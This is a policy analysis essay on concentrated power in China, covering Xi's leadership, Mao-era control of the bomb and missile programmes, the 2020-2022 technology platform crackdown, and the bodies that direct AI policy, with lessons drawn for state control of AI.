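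The Party denies that it must choose between one-man rule and collective rule. In 2007 it defined collective leadership as a division of responsibilities that prevents a single top leader from making arbitrary decisions. Ten years later, the new Politburo used its first meeting to call "centralised and unified leadership by the Party" the highest principle of leadership. Officially, the two are compatible because a collective can act only if its members carry out its decisions. Xi accused Zhou Yongkang, Bo Xilai and other fallen officials from the Hu years of putting themselves above the Party, and some leading cadres of treating their posts as independent kingdoms. On the official view, a core leader who can stop this would make the Central Committee's decisions binding again. The official news agency Xinhua defended Xi's 2017 interviews with senior officials in a similar way, calling them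 fairer and more democratic than the earlier straw polls, which it said had been distorted by vote-buying and personal ties.

This is a reasonable diagnosis of the Hu years, and Shirk, Fewsmith and Czin describe much the same problem. But it does not explain who corrects the core when the core is wrong. The obvious check is the charter's ban on individuals deciding major issues, but the duty to uphold Xi's position makes invoking it dangerous. Tsang and Cheung write that strengthening the Party and strengthening Xi have become "two sides of the same coin". A member who thought Xi was harming the Party would have no official language for saying so.

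### If most of the Politburo opposed Xi

Suppose that Xi wanted a policy that two thirds of the Politburo privately thought was a mistake. The rival accounts lead to different expectations.

On Shirk's account, the members would stay silent and the policy would pass. Xi has revived Mao's practice of making senior officials criticise themselves and pledge loyalty, and Shirk thinks these rituals also make it harder for politicians to organise against him. She would expect resentment to build, and perhaps some concessions on appointments to contain it.

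Fewsmith's account suggests that control of key posts matters more than votes. These include posts in the General Office, the Organization and Propaganda Departments, the security ministries and the Military Commission. A hostile majority can do little while Xi's allies hold these posts, but it could act at once, without any change in the rules, if several of those allies changed sides.

Gueorguiev's argument implies that Xi would avoid a confrontation by taking the matter to a commission he chairs, or by waiting for the next Congress and changing the membership. By the Party's own account, Xi and his colleagues would have a real debate, after which he might persuade them, amend the policy or drop it, and everyone would obey the result. Scholars who emphasise Party law would watch whether officials cited the rule requiring collective decisions or the one requiring loyalty to the core.

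Even if a large majority of members had doubts, they might never discover it, because each could sit through the discussion believing he was alone. PRI (2022) reports on research by Leber and co-authors, who studied China's three leadership transitions since Mao and argue that an old guard of established figures can restrain a leader. To do so, its members often need to trust one another and coordinate, which is difficult under Xi. China Brief notes that the Party requires leaders to record and report their meetings, so a private gathering would itself raise suspicions of factionalism.

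Much of the evidence that outsiders cite fits every account of Xi's power. Unanimous communiqués and pledges of loyalty would look the same whether members agreed with Xi, feared him or had argued with him beforehand. Purges can show that a leader is strong enough to remove people or that he distrusts those around him. Wang Qishan's retirement in 2017 could mean that the age limit still bound Xi, or that Xi found it useful, since Wang became vice president a few months later.

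Other evidence would distinguish between the accounts. Minutes showing that Xi withdrew a major proposal after colleagues objected would support the Party's account, as would an open opponent of Xi keeping a Politburo seat through the next Congress. Gueorguiev's account would fit a case in which one of Xi's commissions adopted a policy that the Politburo had shelved. Fewsmith's would fit a reversal after the loss of a few key posts. The Party doesn't publish the minutes or votes needed for such a test.

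No case has come to light in which Xi asked the leaders he selected for something they thought would ruin the Party, so appointments are the best substitute evidence. According to Shirk, the Standing Committee of 2017 included two people from Jiang's Shanghai network and two associated with Hu, so Xi still had some reason to balance the factions, or chose to. By 2025, Czin described a near-total eviction of both networks from the leadership. This favours the personalist view that Xi selects the leaders, but it is much weaker evidence of how those leaders would respond to such a request.

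## How Mao's China controlled its nuclear and missile programmes

The Party keeps Xi's Politburo discussions secret, but it has published letters and decisions from an earlier strategic programme under a dominant leader. Between 1955 and 1970, China built an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb, ballistic missiles and a satellite. Mao chose the goals and made a few of the biggest decisions himself. Premier Zhou Enlai found people and materials and settled disputes between ministries, while Marshal Nie Rongzhen managed the research.

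The published sources are flattering to all three men. According to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, they include memoirs by participants and their relatives, as well as selected papers of the leaders. Zhou's letters about the first nuclear test were published in 1994 in a Party history journal, whose editors chose what to print.

### The 1955 decision and the Soviet withdrawal

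Nuclear threats during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954 and 1955 did much to convince Mao that China needed the atomic bomb, according to The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb*. On 14 January 1955 Zhou Enlai discussed this with the geologist Li Siguang and the physicist Qian Sanqiang. The next day an enlarged meeting of the Central Secretariat, then the Party's innermost body, decided to develop atomic energy. In *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system* (2025), the historian Chen Yue treats this as the decision to build the bomb. The China Project's article describes *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), by John Wilson Lewis and Xue Litai, as the main account in English.

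Few people outside the leadership would have learned of that aim from official plans. On 31 January 1955, Zhou spoke to the State Council about the need to "master atomic energy" (*Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session of the Fourth Meeting*). The national science plan of 1956 listed only the peaceful uses of atomic energy, though Chen Yue writes that the weapon was implicit in the plan.

Mao could decide to build nuclear weapons and missiles, but he depended on Soviet help to build them. Wang Gong (2025), in *Formation process and contemporary value of "Two Bombs and One Satellite" spirit*, counts three Soviet refusals to help with nuclear weapons, in 1949, 1952 and 1954. In April 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to supply a research reactor and a cyclotron for peaceful work. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to help with weapons as well because he wanted China's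 political support. He stopped that help in June 1959, and by late August 1960 the Soviet specialists had gone home.

The withdrawal halted the plant that enriched uranium for the bomb. Its machines needed a special lubricant and a porous metal membrane to separate the useful isotope, uranium-235. Both had come from the Soviet Union, so Chinese chemists and metallurgists had to work out how to make them. A foreign supplier could therefore interrupt the programme even when nobody in Beijing would have dared to.

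### The 1961 dispute

In July 1959 Zhou passed on the leadership's decision to start from scratch and build a bomb within eight years. By 1961 the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise quickly, had ended in famine, and senior officials disagreed about whether to continue the bomb project. The Atomic Heritage Foundation writes that Mao decided it must continue even if the Chinese had to pawn their trousers. Other accounts attribute the remark to Chen Yi, the foreign minister, who wanted to continue. So officials under Mao could still argue about the cost of a strategic programme, at least before he had ruled on it.

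The leadership followed the decision with detailed orders. *Chinese Communist Party Central Committee Decision with respect to Several Issues* (1961), dated 16 July, listed what other organisations had to give the Second Ministry of Machine Building, which ran the nuclear industry. The ministry was to receive 86 senior scientific and technical staff, 14 directors and Party secretaries of factories and mines, and 78 other officials. The Coal Ministry had to supply a team of shaft miners, the Health Ministry about 50 researchers and doctors and the use of a Beijing hospital, and the trade unions a sanatorium. All the nuclear ministry's freight was to travel as military transport.

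Chen Yue writes that research on nuclear power, medicine and agriculture stopped or shrank once the leaders made the weapon the priority. The order worked because the state employed everyone on the list and the Party managed their careers, so no minister could plausibly keep a valued engineer by offering a higher salary.

### The Central Special Commission

By the end of 1961 the programme had too many supervising bodies. Wang Gong lists a three-man leading group from 1955, an aviation commission, the nuclear ministry, separate commissions for civilian and defence science, a military commission for the defence industry, and a State Council office for the same industry. In 1962 the nuclear ministry proposed a plan to test a bomb within two years. Mao approved it and wrote that everyone should cooperate fully, and the Politburo created the Central Special Commission to enforce that cooperation.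 The commission formally began work on 17 November 1962 with 15 members.

| Members | Their other responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Zhou Enlai, chair | Premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee |
| Li Fuchun, Bo Yibo, Li Xiannian | State planning, the economy and finance |
| He Long, Luo Ruiqing, Zhang Aiping | The armed forces |
| Nie Rongzhen | Civilian and defence science |
| Lu Dingyi | Party propaganda |
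| Liu Jie | The nuclear ministry |
| Zhao Erlu, Sun Zhiyuan, Duan Junyi, Wang Heshou, Gao Yang | Defence industry, machinery, metals and chemicals |

According to Chen Yue, the commission had four tasks:

- to lead nuclear production, construction, weapons research and testing;
- to make the organisations involved work together;
- to supervise the drafting of plans for the nuclear industry and check that people carried them out;
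- to move staff, materials and money as the work required.

Chen Yue describes the commission as rather insubstantial compared with the research institutes. Its strength came from its members' other jobs. If a factory lacked steel or a laboratory lacked staff, the officials who could supply them were members. At each meeting the commission dealt with particular problems and called in the people concerned. Zhou was the only member on the Standing Committee, so disputes that the commission could not settle went to Mao through him.

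At its second meeting, on 29 November 1962, the commission put the atomic bomb ahead of other advanced weapons. After successful tests of both the atomic and hydrogen bombs, Zhou returned some approval powers to the nuclear ministry, and the commission concentrated on missiles and satellites.

### How much freedom the scientists had

Nie's job was to get soldiers, ministries and scientists to share what they knew. In 1961 he told the army's missile academy, the nuclear ministry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences to "twist into one rope", and the defence science commission set up joint groups. The ministries had previously only handed the institutes a list of problems, but now both sides exchanged technical details and agreed on the approach. More than 30 institutes of the Academy of Sciences took on over 300 projects.

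Senior scientists had considerable freedom over methods. In December 1960 Qian Sanqiang's institute set up a separate group to study the theory of the hydrogen bomb, so that the work would not distract the atomic bomb's designers, according to a history in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Yu Min, later known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb, joined a month later. The missile academy also separated science from administration. In 1960 the commander of the air force replaced the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen as its head, and Qian became a deputy to concentrate on technical leadership, according to Science and Technology Daily (2015). He remained a leading figure after the Dongfeng-2, the academy's own missile design, failed its first test flight in March 1962.

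Scientists had much less say over what they worked on. When Huang Yaozeng, a chemist, was ordered to stop trying to synthesise an antibiotic, he compared it to the death of a son. He obeyed, and led two thirds of his institute into defence work. Wang Gong tells the story as an example of selfless service, and Huang may well have seen it that way. But it also suggests that even an eminent chemist could not keep his own project.

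### Who chose the date of the first test

The decisions before the first nuclear test show the division of labour most clearly. According to ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an extract from M. Taylor Fravel's *Active Defense* (2019), the commission put General Zhang Aiping in charge of the preparations in April 1964, and he reported directly to Zhou. On 16 and 17 September the commission debated when to test, and its members split between that October and the spring of 1965.

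Zhou referred the disagreement to Mao. In *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion* (1964), dated 21 September, he set out both dates, added the option of waiting until missiles and a second set of bases were ready, and explained how much preparation each option needed. He asked to see Mao by the 24th and suggested that the Standing Committee and three other leaders attend. Fravel writes that the final decision lay with Mao and Liu Shaoqi, the state president. Mao preferred the earlier date because the bomb would "scare people" anyway.

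The leaders then let the team at the test site choose the exact time. In *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al.* (1964), dated 11 October, Zhou proposed that the team pick a day and hour between 15 and 20 October, according to the weather. His secrecy rules allowed only eight people to know the timing, which excluded most of the commission that had debated it. The bomb exploded on 16 October.

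Soon afterwards Zhou passed on a schedule from the Party leadership: drop a bomb from an aircraft in 1965, fire a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and test a hydrogen bomb in 1967. The programme met all three dates and put a satellite into orbit in 1970.

### What the Cultural Revolution did to the programmes

The last of these tests took place during the Cultural Revolution. One study argued that the missile test of October 1966 was a product of that movement, the work of radicals in the new missile force. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* rejects this, because a meeting chaired by Zhou had approved the test on 11 March 1966, months before the movement began in earnest.

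Nie tried to keep the Cultural Revolution out of the weapons programmes. In August 1966 he proposed that the missile and nuclear test bases postpone it and hold only political education. By March 1967 he was reporting that most defence research institutes were paralysed and asking for the army to take them over. Mao wrote his approval on the report. He also approved Nie's September 1967 plan to reorganise defence research into 18 academies. In August 1969 Zhou was still telling officials to do everything possible to protect advanced research from disruption.

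The essay *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* credits the Central Committee and the army with protecting the programme from Mao's interference. They partly protected it from a movement that Mao had started, but they needed his approval to do so. If he had refused Nie's request in 1967, Nie and Zhou would have had no other authority to ask.

Their protection also failed many individuals. Yao Tongbin, an expert on missile materials, died in June 1968 after members of a political faction beat him. Zhou ordered a list of scientists for special protection only after Yao's death. Zhao Jiuzhang, a founder of the satellite programme, killed himself in October 1968. The Party later honoured both men among the 23 scientists it considered most important to the bombs and the satellite.

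Senior politicians were no safer. Four of the seven vice premiers on the programmes' governing commission (Luo Ruiqing, Lu Dingyi, Bo Yibo and He Long) had fallen from power by the end of 1967. Nie came under attack that year and had to give up his post at the defence science commission in 1969, according to the encyclopedia article *Nie Rongzhen*. The programmes delivered a hydrogen bomb despite losing the four vice premiers, because by then the designs, factories and test sites existed and Mao still wanted the bomb.

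### Who could order a nuclear strike

The power to use the bomb was separate from the power to build it. In 1967 the Central Military Commission issued rules that put the missile force under its direct command, bypassing the regional commanders who controlled other troops. Orders went from the commission to the force's headquarters, then to a missile base and a battalion. Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, finds that Chinese leaders have consistently put strict control ahead of the force's ability to survive an attack.

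The clearest departure came in October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union. Lin Biao, Mao's chosen successor, was running the army's affairs and put the whole army on alert. Lewis and Xue say the order explicitly covered the missile force. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang points out that China's missiles could not then reach a Soviet city. Reliable evidence about Lin's intentions is scarce, so the episode doesn't show whether he could have ordered a launch. But he seems to have had the authority to raise the nuclear force's readiness.

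Citing a 2015 Chinese military book, Cunningham writes that the current rule requires leaders on both the Military Commission and the Politburo Standing Committee to authorise any alert or use of nuclear weapons. A 1996 manual for the missile force mentions only an order from the Military Commission. The two texts are compatible if the political leaders decide first and the commission then transmits the order.

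Physical separation backs up the rule. In 2019 the missile force still kept its warheads in peacetime in a central depot inside a mountain in Shaanxi province, away from the missiles, so neither a rogue missile commander nor the depot's staff would have had both. Cunningham found no evidence that the leaders had given anyone lower down advance permission to fire if the leaders were killed in an attack. China probably has electronic locks on its weapons too, but little is known about them, including whether they require consent from more than one leader.

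This matters more under Xi than it did under Hu. Xi heads both bodies, and his one remaining colleague on the Military Commission has no power to block him. If the joint rule works as written, only the six other members of the Standing Committee could withhold consent. They might have only minutes to meet if China used satellite warning to fire before incoming missiles landed. Cunningham expected China to need about a decade to build satellites that detect missile launches, but it already operates at least three, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear weapons of China*.

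### How far the comparison with AI holds

The state owned the enrichment plant, which was a bottleneck. AI in China, by contrast, has grown mainly in civilian industry, and the armed forces adapt it through a policy of "military-civil fusion" (European Leadership Network, 2023). A company's engineers can resign, and its products have to satisfy customers. The Party can give such a company orders, but it can't assemble the industry by moving 86 specialists between ministries.

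A bigger difference is that a stolen warhead is missing from its depot, whereas a thief can copy a trained AI model's files and leave the originals in place. Guarding one site would therefore not guarantee a monopoly. The data centres needed to train and run the largest models are more like the enrichment plant. They are expensive and hard to hide, and they can depend on foreign equipment, as the plant did in 1960.

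Requiring two committees to agree on nuclear use is also practical because the weapon does nothing until someone gives an order. An AI system that handles tax records or plans supplies for an army may act thousands of times a day, and no committee could approve each action. Control would lie with whoever decided how to train the system, who could use it, and who could change it or switch it off. A leader who cared only about the final order, as Mao could with the bomb, would leave most of these choices to other people.

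The politics of Zhou's commission applies to AI better than the technology does. Its members had wide powers and argued with each other, yet Mao could still dominate. He did not need to attend its meetings, because it brought him the choices that divided it and he could remove almost any member. A powerful AI commission would likewise be poor evidence of collective rule unless it could refuse the leader something he wanted. The scientists' experience is just as relevant, because their knowledge was hard to replace but gave them no way to refuse the work and no reliable protection from violence.

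Management methods can also outlive the people who introduce them. According to a history from NDU Press (2015), the commission was still discussing weapons priorities in 1978 and 1979, after Mao and Zhou had died. Evan Feigenbaum's *China's Techno-Warriors*, as summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2003), argues that the military approach to technology from the years of greatest danger survived into much safer times. Chen Yue goes further and presents the bomb as a model for Xi's new national system. But the bomb programme had a fixed target and a foreign example to follow, so its success is weaker support for using the same methods in a field where nobody knows which approach will work.

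Restraint may be harder to pass on to later leaders. In October 1964 Zhou drafted a promise, reviewed by Mao and other leaders, that China would never use nuclear weapons first. Military planners still treated it as binding in the 1990s, and China still professes it. China also kept its arsenal small for decades. China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) argues that limited means had much to do with this, though many outsiders saw it as a considered philosophy. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021) names Xi's ambition for great-power status as one reason for the recent build-up. If both are right, Xi kept Mao's and Zhou's promise but dropped the small arsenal once China could afford a larger one.

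## The 2020 to 2022 crackdown on technology platforms

Private companies built China's online shops, payment apps and taxi services, whereas government ministries had built its nuclear bomb. Several of these companies now develop AI. Between late 2020 and 2022, officials halted one company's record share sale, fined another 18 billion yuan and pushed a third company to leave the New York Stock Exchange. Regulators issued most of the orders, though press accounts often attribute the campaign to Xi himself. The evidence of his involvement is much stronger for some steps than for others.

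### The halted Ant share sale

Ant Group ran Alipay, one of China's largest payment apps, and arranged small loans for hundreds of millions of people and businesses. Banks supplied almost 98% of the money, so Ant carried little of the risk. In late 2020 it was about to sell $34.4 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, a world record according to China Daily.

Regulators disagreed about Ant. In *Agility Over Stability* (2022), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes how the central bank had worked since 2018 on stricter capital rules for firms like Ant, because it would have to rescue the banks if the loans went bad. But the securities regulator hurried Ant's listing through to help the STAR Market, Shanghai's new technology exchange, which Xi himself had proposed in 2018.

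On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, told a conference in Shanghai that China's state banks thought like pawnshops. The response took ten days:

- On 31 October a committee under Vice Premier Liu He decided that similar financial businesses should face the same regulation. A newspaper affiliated with the central bank began a series of rebuttals of Ma's speech.
- On 2 November the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives. Draft rules published that day would make online lenders fund at least 30% of the loans they issued jointly with banks.
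- On 3 November the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to start. The Hong Kong listing stopped too.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) bases the suspension on the summons and the changed regulatory environment, and cites two articles of the listing rules. Shi (2020) reported in *Postponed Ant Group IPO a legal decision by Shanghai bourse* that the securities regulator also presented the suspension as the exchange's own decision.

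But on 12 November The Wall Street Journal cited unnamed Chinese officials as saying that Xi had personally decided to stop the sale and ordered regulators to investigate, according to Malay Mail (2020). Business Insider's *China's Xi Jinping personally halted Ant's record-breaking $37 billion IPO* (2020) adds that it was unclear whether Xi or another official first suggested stopping it. The report is plausible because an exchange would be very unlikely to cancel the world's largest share sale without approval from a very senior official. But Liu He could have given that approval, and officials who wanted to prevent challenges to the decision had a reason to attribute it to Xi.

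In February 2021 the Journal reported that the sale was also halted because investigators had found that politically connected people stood to profit from it. Euromoney's *Spinning Ant's IPO* names one early investor, Boyu Capital, a fund whose partners included a grandson of Jiang Zemin. If that finding influenced the decision, the central bank's worries about bad loans were only part of the explanation.

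### Alibaba's fine

On 11 December 2020 the Politburo made it a priority to strengthen antitrust enforcement and end the excessive expansion of capital. Thirteen days later the State Administration for Market Regulation, the antitrust authority, announced that it was investigating Alibaba, the online retailer Ma had co-founded, for pressing merchants to sell only through its sites. A competitor had complained about this practice in 2015.

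On 10 April 2021 the authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 sales in China. According to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*, the decision came only four days after the formal charges because the company had waived its right to comment, defend itself or ask for a hearing. Alibaba publicly thanked the regulator, and its executives expected no material effect on the business.

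### DiDi's listing, delisting and fine

DiDi, which handled most of China's ride-hailing trips, held data on where hundreds of millions of people went. Caixin Global (2021) reported that regulators summoned DiDi and 33 other internet companies in April 2021. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, suggested that DiDi delay its New York share sale and review its network security weeks before the sale went ahead, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Euronews (2021).

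DiDi denied having received an explicit warning. In *How Didi's data debacle doomed China's love affair with Wall Street*, Chandler, McGregor and Barrett (2021) point out that the Cyberspace Administration had no legal power over foreign listings and had never stopped one. DiDi's investors wanted their money, and the company went ahead with the listing on 30 June, raising $4.4 billion.

On 2 July the Cyberspace Administration opened a cybersecurity review and stopped DiDi from registering new users. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove DiDi's app. The shares fell 5% on the first day of the review and a further 25% when trading resumed after the holiday weekend. Fortune (2021) reported in November that regulators had considered forcing a delisting since that summer. DiDi announced in December that it would leave the New York exchange, and left in June 2022. At its lowest point, it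 had lost more than 80% of its market value, according to Bloomberg figures in Asia Business Daily's *China imposes 1.5 trillion won fine on Didi Chuxing*.

On 21 July 2022, the Cyberspace Administration fined DiDi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and president, Liu Qing, 1 million yuan each. The official explanation, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe 'Despicable' Data Abuses* (2022), lists 16 violations, including the excessive collection of 107 million facial recognition records. The regulator kept its national security findings secret. It also accused DiDi of "feigning compliance", a charge that the Party often brings against its own officials. Two of the three data laws the regulator cited took effect only after the investigation had begun, though it argued that the violations had continued after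 the laws took effect.

### Data laws, tutoring and games

The legislature passed the Data Security Law in June 2021 and the Personal Information Protection Law in August. The Cyberspace Administration then required companies with large amounts of personal data to pass a security review before listing abroad. DiDi had listed in New York without passing such a review, and later companies could no longer do so.

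In July 2021 the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council jointly banned companies from making a profit on tutoring in core school subjects. They also barred tutoring firms from raising money on the stock market. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) cites tutoring as an industry worth tens of billions of dollars that the government was willing to destroy. In August the publishing regulator limited people under 18 to one hour of online games a day on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, and none on other days.

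Chandler and colleagues estimate that Chinese technology giants lost more than $800 billion in value between February and early July 2021. Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More* puts the total loss for the crackdown at over $1 trillion. A United States law of December 2020, which threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges, also contributed to the losses.

### How officials control companies that the state does not own

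Officials' simplest tool was withholding regulatory approval. A company needs permission to lend, show videos or sell shares, so officials can change its plans by refusing it. They stopped Ant this way without first proving in court that it had broken a law.

Cybersecurity review is harsher because it can freeze part of a business before anyone has established a violation. An office inside the Cyberspace Administration coordinates these reviews among 12 ministries, including the police and state security ministries, according to South China Morning Post's *Didi Chuxing 'forced its way' to a New York listing*. DiDi was the office's first public case against a Chinese company.

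The Party also has its own organisations inside companies, and its charter requires one wherever at least three Party members work. In a state-owned company the Party committee discusses major decisions, but in a private one it has the narrower formal role of promoting the Party's policies and seeing that the company obeys the law. Officials can use these committees to gather information and persuade companies, but the decisive orders to Ant, Alibaba and DiDi came from outside regulators.

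"Golden shares" are small state stakes with special rights. Asia Society's *Technology* (2024) reports that a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration holds such stakes in ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and in the social media company Weibo. In an interview with The Wire China, Zhang said that the stakes give the state a seat on the board, mostly to supervise content and help appoint an editor. The state's representative can also veto some mergers and share sales. That veto might have stopped DiDi's listing if the state had held such a stake in the company. In return for the stake, a company finds it easier to get a video licence.

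Zhang warned against exaggerating this power. The golden share at ByteDance, for example, is in a Chinese subsidiary that holds a licence and is separate from TikTok. The approach has since spread to AI, and a national fund now has a small voting stake in the AI company DeepSeek, according to Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*. The rights attached to such stakes belong to state funds and agencies, so a later leadership could use them as easily as Xi's leadership can.

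### What is known about Xi's part

Public records, anonymous reports and guesses about Xi's role often run together in accounts of the crackdown. The table separates them.

| Step | Who acted | Documented action by Xi | What rests on press reports or inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant share sale | Financial regulators and the Shanghai exchange | No published order | The Journal's unnamed officials said that Xi ordered the halt |
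| Alibaba fine | Market regulator | Led the Politburo that set the antitrust priority; chaired a Party commission meeting on platforms in March 2021 | Inference that the regulator was following these signals |
| DiDi review and fine | Cyberspace Administration | Chaired the Party commission that the agency serves | Inference that he knew of the case and perhaps approved it |
| Data laws | Legislature | Signed them as president, which is a formality | Inference that he wanted tighter control of data |
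| Tutoring ban | General offices of the Central Committee and State Council | Chaired the reform commission that approved the policy in May 2021 | Inference about how much of the detail was his |
| Limits on games | Publishing regulator | No published order | Inference from his wider concern about young people |

Xi's link to the tutoring ban is the best documented, although the Ant case is cited more often as proof of his personal control. The DiDi case is harder to judge. Officials at the Cyberspace Administration would have taken a risk by attacking such a prominent company against Xi's wishes, because their agency is the office of a commission he led until he reportedly handed it to Cai Qi in 2023. But that shows only that they expected him to approve, not that he ordered the action.

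### A command from the top or competition among agencies

One explanation is that the crackdown was an order from the top. Steve Tsang, who co-wrote the book on Xi's political thought, told Chandler and colleagues that Xi clearly wanted to make sure no technology company thought itself big enough to ignore the Party. Singer and Sheehan connect the campaign to Xi's "common prosperity" policy against inequality, and argue that economic growth of 8.4% in 2021 made the damage look bearable. An order from the top would explain why agencies that had left the platforms alone for years all acted against them within months.

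Zhang's explanation begins with what the leaders do not know. They have great power but little time or expertise, so they leave most decisions to agencies whose officials depend on them for promotion. Regulation then moves through a cycle:

1. The leaders favour an industry, as they did with internet companies from about 2015. Agencies avoid strict enforcement, and bad news travels upwards slowly.
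2. A crisis brings the problem to the leaders' attention. Ma's speech did this for Ant, because financial officials stopped holding back and reported the matter to the top.
3. The leaders signal a change without settling the details. Each agency tries to prove its loyalty and to take territory before its rivals do. Courts seldom intervene and companies rarely fight back, so the agencies go too far.
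4. Investment and growth suffer, the leaders signal relief, and the agencies become timid again.

Several agencies exceeded their powers or gained new ones. In January 2021 the central bank published draft rules that raised the possibility of breaking up payment companies. The antitrust law did not provide for break-ups, and the central bank had no authority to enforce that law. The market regulator sent Alibaba a letter with 16 requests, many on subjects its investigation had not covered, such as data protection. The regulator's antitrust bureau rose in rank and reportedly planned to grow from about 40 officials to 150.

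The new posts and ranks are weak support for Zhang's argument, because the agencies would have gained them even if Xi had given a detailed order. The central bank's draft is better evidence, since a leader directing the campaign closely would have had little reason to let one agency claim another's powers.

The timing of the DiDi case also favours Zhang's account. If the leadership had already decided to keep the company out of New York, it could have blocked the listing instead of letting DiDi raise $4.4 billion from foreign investors and then driving down its share price. Zhang interprets the review as the Cyberspace Administration's retaliation after DiDi ignored its advice. The tutoring ban better fits the explanation that the leadership ordered the crackdown, because the Party's central offices issued the specific prohibitions themselves.

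Zhang agrees that the top leadership stopped Ant's share sale and started the campaign. The two explanations differ mostly on who chose the later targets, penalties and dates, and the evidence there points more to the agencies than to Xi.

The companies were clearly too weak to resist. Alibaba gave up its defence, DiDi lost its listing after it ignored informal advice, and Ma had to surrender control of Ant. Rich and well-connected shareholders could not save any of them. But the companies would also have obeyed an order from Liu He or an ambitious regulator if they believed the leadership backed it. Their obedience is therefore strong evidence of the party-state's power, but much weaker evidence that Xi directed the details.

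### The easing and the 2025 founders' meeting

The same bodies signaled the start of the retreat. In March 2022 Liu He's committee promised to finish the campaign against large platforms soon, and in April the Politburo called for the platforms' healthy development. Economic growth fell to 3.1% that year, according to Singer and Sheehan, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. DiDi's app returned to app stores in January 2023. In July the financial regulators closed their case against Ant and fined it about 7 billion yuan.

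Nothing published shows whether colleagues persuaded Xi to ease the pressure or whether he changed his own mind. The companies regained some influence, at least over details. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration softened its draft rules on generative AI after scholars and companies objected. Zhang told The Wire China that no company had been investigated for data violations since those rules took effect.

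In December 2023 the games regulator published draft rules that alarmed investors. Zhang thinks it simply wanted an accomplishment to report before the end of the year. If so, officials could still unsettle a whole industry without an instruction from Xi.

On 17 February 2025 Xi met the heads of private companies in Beijing. The guests included Jack Ma, Pony Ma of Tencent, Ren Zhengfei of the telecoms company Huawei, and Liang Wenfeng, whose company DeepSeek had released a leading AI model the month before. Xi told them that their difficulties were temporary and encouraged them to expand. This was his most direct documented intervention in this episode, but he settled no particular case and left regulators to work out what his more supportive stance required of them. Baidu's shares fell sharply that day after investors noticed that its founder, Robin Li, was missing from the guest list.

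## Who directs AI policy today

Xi gives general guidance on AI policy and leaves the details to others, much as he did with the company founders in February 2025. The Party's central commissions, the State Council, several ministries and a provincial government stand between Xi and a laboratory. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* mapped these bodies after China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. Almost all of China's AI regulations come from the ministries and agencies of similar rank. The bodies above them give political direction and approval but seldom deal with technical requirements.

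### The commissions above the ministries

The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in March 2023, has the broadest formal authority over research. The premier had chaired the most important of the four government leading groups it replaced, according to *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung 2025). Its published tasks include deliberating on national science strategies, choosing major research projects and coordinating the national laboratories. Cheung expects it to get competing agencies to agree on a strategy, which the Standing Committee then approves. The science ministry serves as its office and drafts the details.

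The commission's director is Ding Xuexiang, the senior vice premier, not Xi, although this became public only in June 2024. Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026) still listed him as director in January 2026. In October he discussed AI governance with foreign executives and academics, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026).

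Ding trained as a materials scientist and, by Cheung's account, spent ten years as Xi's chief of staff. Xi may have been delegating a major portfolio, or giving it to someone he could trust to follow his wishes. Cheung argues that Xi keeps the final decision because the commission reports to him directly or through bodies he leads. This is a reasonable inference from the positions Xi holds, but no published case shows Xi overruling Ding or Ding resisting Xi.

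There is good evidence that Ding formally heads the commission, but the Party has disclosed little about its work, and there is very little evidence of what it has decided on AI. A report by Beijing's city science committee showed that the commission had met three times by the start of 2024. Besides Ding, the only member Cheung could confirm was the minister of natural resources. The science minister, Yin Hejun, said in July 2024 that the new arrangements had sped up work in AI and other fields, and that the commission had approved several major national projects. The authorities had announced only one of these, which concerned minerals deep underground.

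Cheung sees Ding's commission as a return to the Party-led model of Zhou Enlai's bomb commission, though it covers a much larger and more commercial field. It has less power over military research than Zhou's did, because a group under the Central Military Commission handles defence technology and a separate Party commission oversees technology with both civilian and military uses. Ding's commission would therefore probably lose authority over a civilian AI model once the armed forces adapted it.

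Xi also chairs the National Security Commission. In May 2023 he told it that the security establishment must adopt "extreme thinking". He did not explain the phrase, but Chinese leaders had been warning officials since 2022 to prepare for worst-case scenarios. The commission could press any ministry to treat AI as a security problem, but other agencies write the AI rules.

### The regulator, the planners and two ministries

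Four agencies do most of the daily work on AI policy:

- The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, writes and enforces most of the binding rules. It runs a system of compulsory registration and testing before companies release their models. The tests began with political content, and the agency has since turned to cyberattacks, psychological harm and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.
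- The National Development and Reform Commission, a government planning agency despite its name, oversees the spread of AI through the economy and helps plan the country's computing network. In March 2025 it announced an investment fund of 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion), according to The Wire China.
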